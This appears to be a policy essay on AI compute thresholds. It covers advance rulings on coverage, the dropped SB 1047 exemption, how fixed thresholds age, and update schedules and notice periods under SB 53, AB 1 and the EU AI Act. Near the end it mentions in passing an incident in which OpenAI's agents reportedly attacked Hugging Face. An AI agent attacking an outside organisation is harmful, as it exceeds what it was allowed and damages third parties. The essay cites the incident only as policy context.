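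A letter ruling binds the IRS, but only for the taxpayer who asked and only if the facts they gave were complete and accurate. The IRS can revoke a ruling but seldom does so retroactively if the taxpayer relied on it in good faith. It publishes its rulings with names and other identifying details removed. Other taxpayers can learn from them but can't cite them as precedent.

The Securities and Exchange Commission offers weaker protection. In a no-action letter, its staff state that they would not recommend enforcement if a company did what it described. The letter doesn't bind the commissioners, a court or a private plaintiff, and the staff can change their minds. The staff have no deadline for replying. The agency publishes the letters, but a company can ask it to delay publication for up to 120 days.

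Exporters can ask the Commerce Department which category of its control list a product belongs to. Under its regulations, the department should answer within 14 days, although complicated requests can take longer. The answer can become outdated when the department changes the list. It also covers only the category and does not establish that the product is subject to the export rules. AI developers usually need to know whether a law applies to them at all.

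The EU's customs system is a closer model. An importer can ask customs officials for a binding decision on how they will classify a product, and the officials normally have 120 days to answer after accepting the application. The decision binds the importer and the customs authorities of every member state for three years. If the tariff changes sooner, the importer can sometimes keep using the decision for up to six months to complete contracts it has already signed.

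### A ruling for a planned training run

An AI developer would need an answer before the relevant facts exist. It could describe its revenue, the type of model it plans to build, the planned compute, any base model and what it knows about that model's training, and where it intends to release the new model. The regulator could then rule on whether the new model is covered without judging whether it would be safe.

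A company might want to add 2 × 10^25 operations to another developer's base model, which was trained with 9 × 10^25. Its problem under California's SB 53 is mostly the legal question of whether the other developer's compute counts as its own. An official could answer that before the company bought any computing time. The official might rule that the company is not a frontier developer as long as it uses less than 3 × 10^25 operations itself and does not act on behalf of the original developer. The company could check both conditions every day of the run.

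The regulator would also need a deadline for answering, perhaps 30 days, and a rule for what happens if it misses that deadline. The rule could let the developer act on its own stated interpretation until the answer arrives, without risking a penalty for that period. If the regulator later changed its answer, the new answer should apply only to future training, unless the developer had hidden or misstated something important.

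An official body needs legal authority to give such answers. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 but issues formal legal opinions to public officials, not private companies. The legislature would probably have to create a procedure for companies and specify how far a ruling protects the one that requested it. In Europe, the AI Office already encourages informal contact with providers during training. A binding answer for models below the threshold would need a firmer legal basis, since Article 52 only lets providers submit arguments with a notification.

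### The exemption that California dropped

An early version of California's SB 1047 would have let developers decide for themselves whether a model qualified for an exemption. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on June 5, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training a covered model. The developer needed reasonable assurance that the model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon.

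A developer could claim the exemption for a planned model if its general capability would be no greater than that of another exempt model, or of a model outside the law that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to send its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury. The exemption came early, but it didn't bind the state because no official had to approve it.

A developer that made an honest mistake stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and shut the model down until it met the full requirements. This protected it from penalties, but a company that had spent $100 million on training could still be delayed if the final tests showed that it had to stop using the model and build the safeguards it had thought unnecessary.

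Legislators had already tried to make the exemption easier to use. Earlier text required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June version required reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean full certainty. Some start-ups still feared prosecution over a wrong forecast. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime, but a small company might not have wanted to take the risk.

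Later amendments removed the exemption before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. One likely reason is that the June text also added the $100 million cost floor, which excluded most of the companies that would have wanted an exemption. The exemption also required an unreliable forecast. A self-certified exemption based on planned compute would be much easier to use and check.

The table compares these ways of getting an answer.

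| Device | When the answer comes | Whom it binds | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Once the developer can estimate its compute | The provider, unless it rebuts the presumption | Only by changing the threshold |
| EU rebuttal accepted | After notification, with no deadline | The Commission, while the facts hold | Yes, if facts change or were wrong |
| EU designation below the threshold | At any time, probably after release | The provider, from the day it is informed | Yes, the provider can ask after six months |
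| EU guidelines | On publication, for everyone | The Commission in practice, but not courts | Yes, at any time |
| Tax letter ruling | Usually within months | The IRS, for one taxpayer | Yes, but seldom for the past |
| Securities no-action letter | No deadline | Nobody formally | Yes |
| US export classification | 14 days under the regulations | Covers the product's category only | Yes, or outdated by a new list |
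| EU customs decision | Normally within 120 days | The importer and all EU customs authorities | Yes, or ended early by a new tariff |
| SB 1047 exemption (never enacted) | Before training, from the developer itself | Nobody but the developer | Yes, the developer had to report errors |

### Staff, secrets and changed plans

Regulators have few staff to spare for rulings on coverage. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Rulings need not take much of their time, because few companies are near a threshold and the largest developers already know they are covered. If 50 companies a year asked and each answer took one person two weeks, the work would occupy two or three people. Fees could pay for them, with a discount for start-ups. Rulings would also save staff time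 later by reducing disputes about scope.

The cost could rise sharply if every company that fine-tunes a model asked for a letter to show its customers. A regulator could refuse requests that its published guidance already answers. It could also answer repeated questions in general guidance, so that companies with the same question would not each need a ruling.

Developers may hesitate to describe a future model to officials because training plans are valuable to competitors and they fear the question might attract an investigation. These are weak reasons for a provider above the EU threshold, because it has to report its compute anyway and the Commission must protect trade secrets. They are stronger for a company well below the threshold, which has no duty to report. Such a company could ask for a preliminary view anonymously through a lawyer, then identify itself if it wanted a binding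 answer.

Private rulings also give companies a chance to influence the regulator. A large laboratory can send experienced lawyers to argue for a favorable reading, while a start-up may not know that the reading exists. The secret US framework of 2026 drew this complaint when officials showed it to selected companies. If the regulator published every ruling with the company's name removed, smaller developers could use the same reasoning, and critics could see whether the regulator was steadily narrowing the law. The regulator could delay publication until the model's release to protect the training plan. It would also have to publish refusals, or the public would see only the exemptions.

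The hardest problem is that developers change their plans. A company that promised to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations may find that the model needs another 3 × 10^25, and a ruling on the original plan doesn't settle whether the law covers the new one. This is a good reason for rulings to set numerical limits and require developers to report before exceeding them. If the regulator needs 30 days to answer a follow-up request, the developer has to ask at least 30 days before the run would reach the limit. Otherwise it must pause the run, accept that the law may cover the model, or give up the extra training.

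## Changing a threshold without surprising developers

An official ruling on a planned training run gives a developer little certainty if the threshold can change. If a developer has promised to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations, its model is not covered while the threshold is 10^26, but it could be if the legislature lowers the threshold to 10^25 halfway through the run.

A threshold that never changes would not surprise developers, but because they use more computing power every year, it would cover more and more models, including many that are nowhere near the most advanced. If officials can change the threshold, they can keep the law limited to the models it was written for, but developers then have to guess what the threshold will be when they finish training.

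### How fast a fixed number ages

If the compute of the largest training runs doubles every six months, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

6 months × log₂(10) ≈ 20 months

If the training compute of the largest run doubles every six months, a run that set the record in December 2026 would use a tenth of the record compute by August 2028. That rate is fourfold growth a year, the low end of the four- to fivefold range for notable models between 2010 and May 2024. At fivefold growth, the record would increase tenfold in about 17 months.

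Epoch AI's estimates for two record-setting models fit the faster rate. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. Two models are weak evidence, and the rate since then is harder to establish because most leading developers don't publish their compute figures.

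In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Earlier that year, Epoch AI had projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, figures quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. The projection extends past trends, so it holds only if they continue. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation was still using it to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would soon cover a couple of hundred.

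Those 200 models would belong to fewer than 200 companies, because a large laboratory may release several a year. Some of the 200 will also be old versions that nobody offers any more. The three states reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. However, Epoch AI counts only notable models, while the laws also apply to obscure ones. The number of regulated companies will probably grow, but much more slowly than the number of models.

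Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this growth "scope creep" and gives it as the reason California reviews its definitions every year.

### Up or down?

People who want to update a threshold disagree about the direction. If a law is meant for the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, suggested testing every model above the threshold and raising it if the tests found nothing dangerous. If the threshold rose slowly, only a handful of the largest developers would ever have to comply. The piece acknowledged the case for lowering the threshold, which is that better training methods will bring dangerous abilities to smaller models, and left that question open.

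If a law is meant for models above a certain level of danger, its compute threshold should fall as methods improve. By the estimate cited earlier, better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that figure, would need only about 5 × 10^24 in December 2026. Over the same 38 months, the largest training runs would have grown about 80-fold at four times a year, so a threshold that followed them would be at 8 × 10^27, about 1,500 times higher than one that followed a fixed level of ability. Both growth rates are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

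In SB 53, California's legislature told the Department of Technology to keep the definitions focused on frontier models. But in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it also said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might need legislation later. A developer reading the statute therefore cannot tell whether the next change will keep the focus on the frontier or extend coverage to other models. The legislature could easily fix this by stating which aim should govern updates to the compute threshold.

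### Who can move the line

In the EU, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation adopted under a power in the AI Act. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Developers therefore normally get at least three months' public notice, but the period can be shorter if both institutions say early that they will not object. The Commission has not changed the threshold so far.

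Article 51(3) requires the Commission to consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant for a few leading models. Developers can therefore predict the procedure for changing the threshold, but not whether it will go up or down.

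California has moved away from letting officials change the threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 fixed its definition of a covered model only until January 1, 2027, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows. After that, a state agency would have updated the definition by regulation every year. Early versions of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Legislators removed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and left the Department of Technology to report annually to the legislature. This makes the threshold easy to review but slow to update, whereas the draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues had asked for thresholds "to be flexible and readily updated", in a passage quoted in BCLP's *From veto to victory*.

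A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would return to the earlier approach. One of the tests in the text filed with the California Attorney General is training above 10^26 operations or an adjusted threshold that a new commission would set by regulation.

The lawyers Gray and Noveroske (2026) warned companies in January that the review of SB 53's definitions could change the law's scope significantly. The review can do so only if the legislature acts on it, so it serves more as an early warning of a possible change. The statute (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*) also requires the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes, so developers in California have to watch Congress too.

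The first report is due by January 1, 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until June 1, 2026, and said it might publish all of them with the submitters' names. As of early December, it does not seem to have published the comments or the report. In August, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed nothing as filed.

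Other officials proposed changes before the Department of Technology's report was due. On November 18, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced separate recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which includes the department. They included state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. On December 7, 25 days before the report's deadline, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25. A developer relying on the official review to learn about changes in scope would not have known about the bill when it was introduced.

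### Numbers that move on a timetable

A legislature could publish the threshold for several years at once. Suppose it started at 10^26 and multiplied the figure by four each year:

threshold after n years = 10^26 × 4^n

After three years the threshold would be 6.4 × 10^27. If the largest runs had grown only threefold a year, it would be 2.4 times too high, and if they had grown fivefold, it would be about half what it should be. A fixed threshold would be too low by a factor of 27 in the slower case and 125 in the faster one. A mediocre forecast is therefore much better than none, and developers could plan around it years ahead.

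The legislature could also let an agency correct the schedule, but only for dates at least 18 months away. A developer starting a run would know the figure that would apply at release, and a bad forecast would do damage for only 18 months. A rising schedule has a more serious problem if the law is meant to address danger, because it would exempt models as dangerous as the ones it used to cover.

US merger law ties a threshold to gross national product. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before completing deals above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000, with yearly adjustments starting in 2005. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure each year, usually in January, and it takes effect 30 days later. In 2025 it rose by about 6%, from $119.5 million to $126.4 million. Few companies are surprised by a change of that size, and no company can do much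 to influence gross national product.

No official statistic tracks training compute, and a few companies determine its trend. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold that officials revise annually will fall to a quarter of its intended level, relative to that trend, just before the next revision. An index would suit a cost threshold better than a compute threshold. Each January a regulator could publish the number of operations that $100 million buys at market prices, which would give developers a compute figure for the year without arguments about what their own chips cost.

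A relative threshold would follow the leaders directly. For example, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far:

T = M ÷ 10

Suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If that run is Grok 3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 4.6 × 10^25, and a developer planning a run of 10^26 is covered. But if a rival has secretly finished a run of 2 × 10^27 for internal use, the true threshold is 2 × 10^26. The developer could not learn this from anything published, so it will spend money complying with a law that does not cover it.

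Counting only publicly known runs does not help much, because most of the figures are estimates by outsiders. If the true figure for Grok 3 could be three times higher or lower, the threshold could be anywhere from about 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so a run of 10^26 could fall on either side of it.

Because a record can only rise, news of a larger training run can release a developer from the law but can't bring one under it. A developer would be covered unexpectedly only if somebody corrected an estimate downwards. The companies with the largest runs would also gain some control over other developers' duties. A leader could free its smaller competitors from the law by announcing a huge run, or leave them covered by keeping the run secret.

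A regulator could solve most of this by collecting developers' compute figures in confidence and announcing one threshold for the coming year. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest figure, anyone could multiply it by ten and learn the leader's compute. The regulator could hide that figure well enough by averaging the five largest training runs or rounding the threshold to the nearest of a few set values. Developers would then have a published number, and the regulator would be responsible for keeping the underlying figures confidential.

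The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal technical agency, to write a "dynamic" definition based on relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry, and to set up a process for updating it. An agency can react to new methods faster than a legislature. But whether developers can plan depends on the procedure, and an agency may define a covered model without publishing the definition, as the unpublished federal framework of 2026 shows. Arnold and Bernardo also worry that state agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to update definitions well. They recommend naming a competent agency, giving it resources, and requiring periodic reviews with set procedures and consistent timelines.

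| Way of setting the line | What a developer knows before training | What could surprise it | Does the line follow the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number in a statute | The number, until a new law changes it | New legislation | No |
| Schedule published years ahead | The number for each year | Very little | Roughly, if the forecast is decent |
| Yearly index | This year's number and a fair guess at next year's | A jump in the index | Yes, up to a year late |
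| Fraction of the largest actual run | Not much, because rivals' runs may be secret | A rival's disclosure or a corrected estimate | Yes |
| The same fraction, announced yearly by a regulator | This year's number | Next year's announcement | Yes, up to a year late |
| Number set by an agency when it sees fit | The current number | The next rule, unless the law requires notice | Yes, if the agency has the staff |

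For a law about the most advanced models, a published schedule of thresholds with corrections only for distant years looks like the best of these options. It gives up a little accuracy but gives developers almost as much certainty as a fixed threshold would.

### The dispute over 10^25

The debate over the US proposals of late 2026 has been about where to set a single numerical threshold. None of the proposals is known mainly for changing the threshold on a schedule.

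On October 16, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Its main rival, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), grew out of the bipartisan House draft and used 10^26 in its July text. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version in November.

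David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the lower figure the next day. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer the frontier, since Grok 3 used about 46 times as many in early 2025. He is also right to say "eventually", because the cost of reaching a fixed threshold keeps falling. At the chip price used in earlier examples, 10^25 operations cost about $5.6 million. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same training run would cost less than $2 million after three years.

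"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, though, since most start-ups build on other companies' models and train very little themselves. It becomes more plausible if a law counts the original developer's compute toward the total of a company that modifies the model, a question SB 53 leaves unsettled. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. A start-up that fine-tunes it would stay under a threshold of 10^26, but would be treated as having made a frontier model if the threshold were 10^25 and Meta's compute counted. Legislators who lower the threshold should therefore specify in the same bill whose compute counts.

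Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 while never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Under the draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that if Congress overrides state laws it should at least create a system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

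If only Congress could change the compute threshold in a federal law, developers could at first plan around it easily. But Congress would probably leave the threshold unchanged for years and then change it hurriedly after something went wrong, which is the kind of surprise developers most need to avoid.

California's AB 1 uses the same lower compute threshold, according to Mowshowitz, who supports the bill and expects changes to its technical details. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan bases her case for the bill mainly on last summer's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. She points out that it is unclear whether any of these incidents met SB 53's conditions for a report to the government. That is a good reason to rewrite the reporting rules, but it does not explain the lower threshold, since OpenAI would almost certainly be covered at 10^26 too.

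The better arguments for a threshold of 10^25 operations are that training methods have improved so much since 2023 and that the number would match the EU's. A company selling in both places could compare its training compute with a single number, although the two laws would still count some operations differently. The main argument against 10^25 is that it would cover many more models. Epoch AI's list had 33 above 10^25 by mid-2025, when at most a few were above 10^26.

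AB 1 softens the effect by applying its strongest requirements only to developers that meet a $100 million spending test. A start-up that spends $20 million a year and trains one model with 2 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53. Under AB 1, it would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and would probably have to assess the model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. It would not have to accept a state-assigned evaluator on its premises.

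That answers most of Sacks's objection for California, since some start-ups would face the light duties but none would face the expensive ones. But the $100 million threshold is also fixed, and AI research budgets are growing quickly. Unless legislators index it, more companies will move into the upper tier each year without anyone deciding that they should.

Congress could still make AB 1's threshold irrelevant. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the bipartisan House draft, which would block state laws for three years, could conflict with some of the new Californian requirements. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations for late 2027 is below the threshold in all three states today. By the time it releases the model, it could be above the threshold in California, above a federal one, or still not covered by any US threshold.

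### Runs under way and models already released

White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on January 1. If AB 1 follows the same calendar, developers will see its final text about three months before it applies. A large training run takes roughly that long, so a company could fund a run under one threshold and finish it under another. Legislators can also make a bill take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote.

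The notice period should cover the time from buying the computing power to releasing the model. If a company needs six months to secure chips, three to train and three more for fine-tuning and tests, it needs a year's notice. At the pace assumed above, methods improve by a factor of about 2.5 in that year, so a legislature that wants to lower the threshold should choose a number that will suit the day it takes effect rather than the day of the vote.

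For runs already under way, the simplest rule is that the threshold in force on the first day of training applies until release. Developers would then be tempted to start a small run just before the change and keep adding to it. To prevent this, the law could protect only the amount of compute in a plan filed at the start, and only if the developer released the model within, say, a year. Merger law instead applies the threshold in force when the deal closes. This rarely hurts merging companies, because the merger threshold almost always rises.

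A change to a threshold also needs a rule for models that have already been trained. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model. If AB 1 keeps those words, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 would become a frontier developer on the day the bill took effect, even if it had since stopped training large models. If the European Commission lowered its threshold without a transition period, providers of older models might have only the usual two weeks to find their records, count the operations and notify the Commission.

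A fair rule would separate duties that a company can still perform from those it can't. The developer of a released model can report incidents and protect weights it has kept private, but it cannot assess risks before a release that has already happened. When the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, the Act gave developers of models already on the market two more years to comply. A delegated act that lowered the threshold could include a similar but shorter grace period.

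Companies near a spending or revenue threshold could get similar protection. In 2019 France changed many of its headcount rules so that a new duty applies only after a company has been above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years. Five years would be far too long for AI, but requiring two would stop a single expensive training run from moving a small laboratory into the upper tier.

None of these protections is necessary when a regulator raises the threshold. A developer that the law no longer covers loses nothing by hearing about the change late, so a higher threshold can take effect at once.

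A legislature can give a year's notice of a lower threshold if officials can act against individual dangerous models in the meantime. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the current threshold, and AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Such powers address the strongest objection to long notice, which is that the public might otherwise have to wait a year for protection from such a model.
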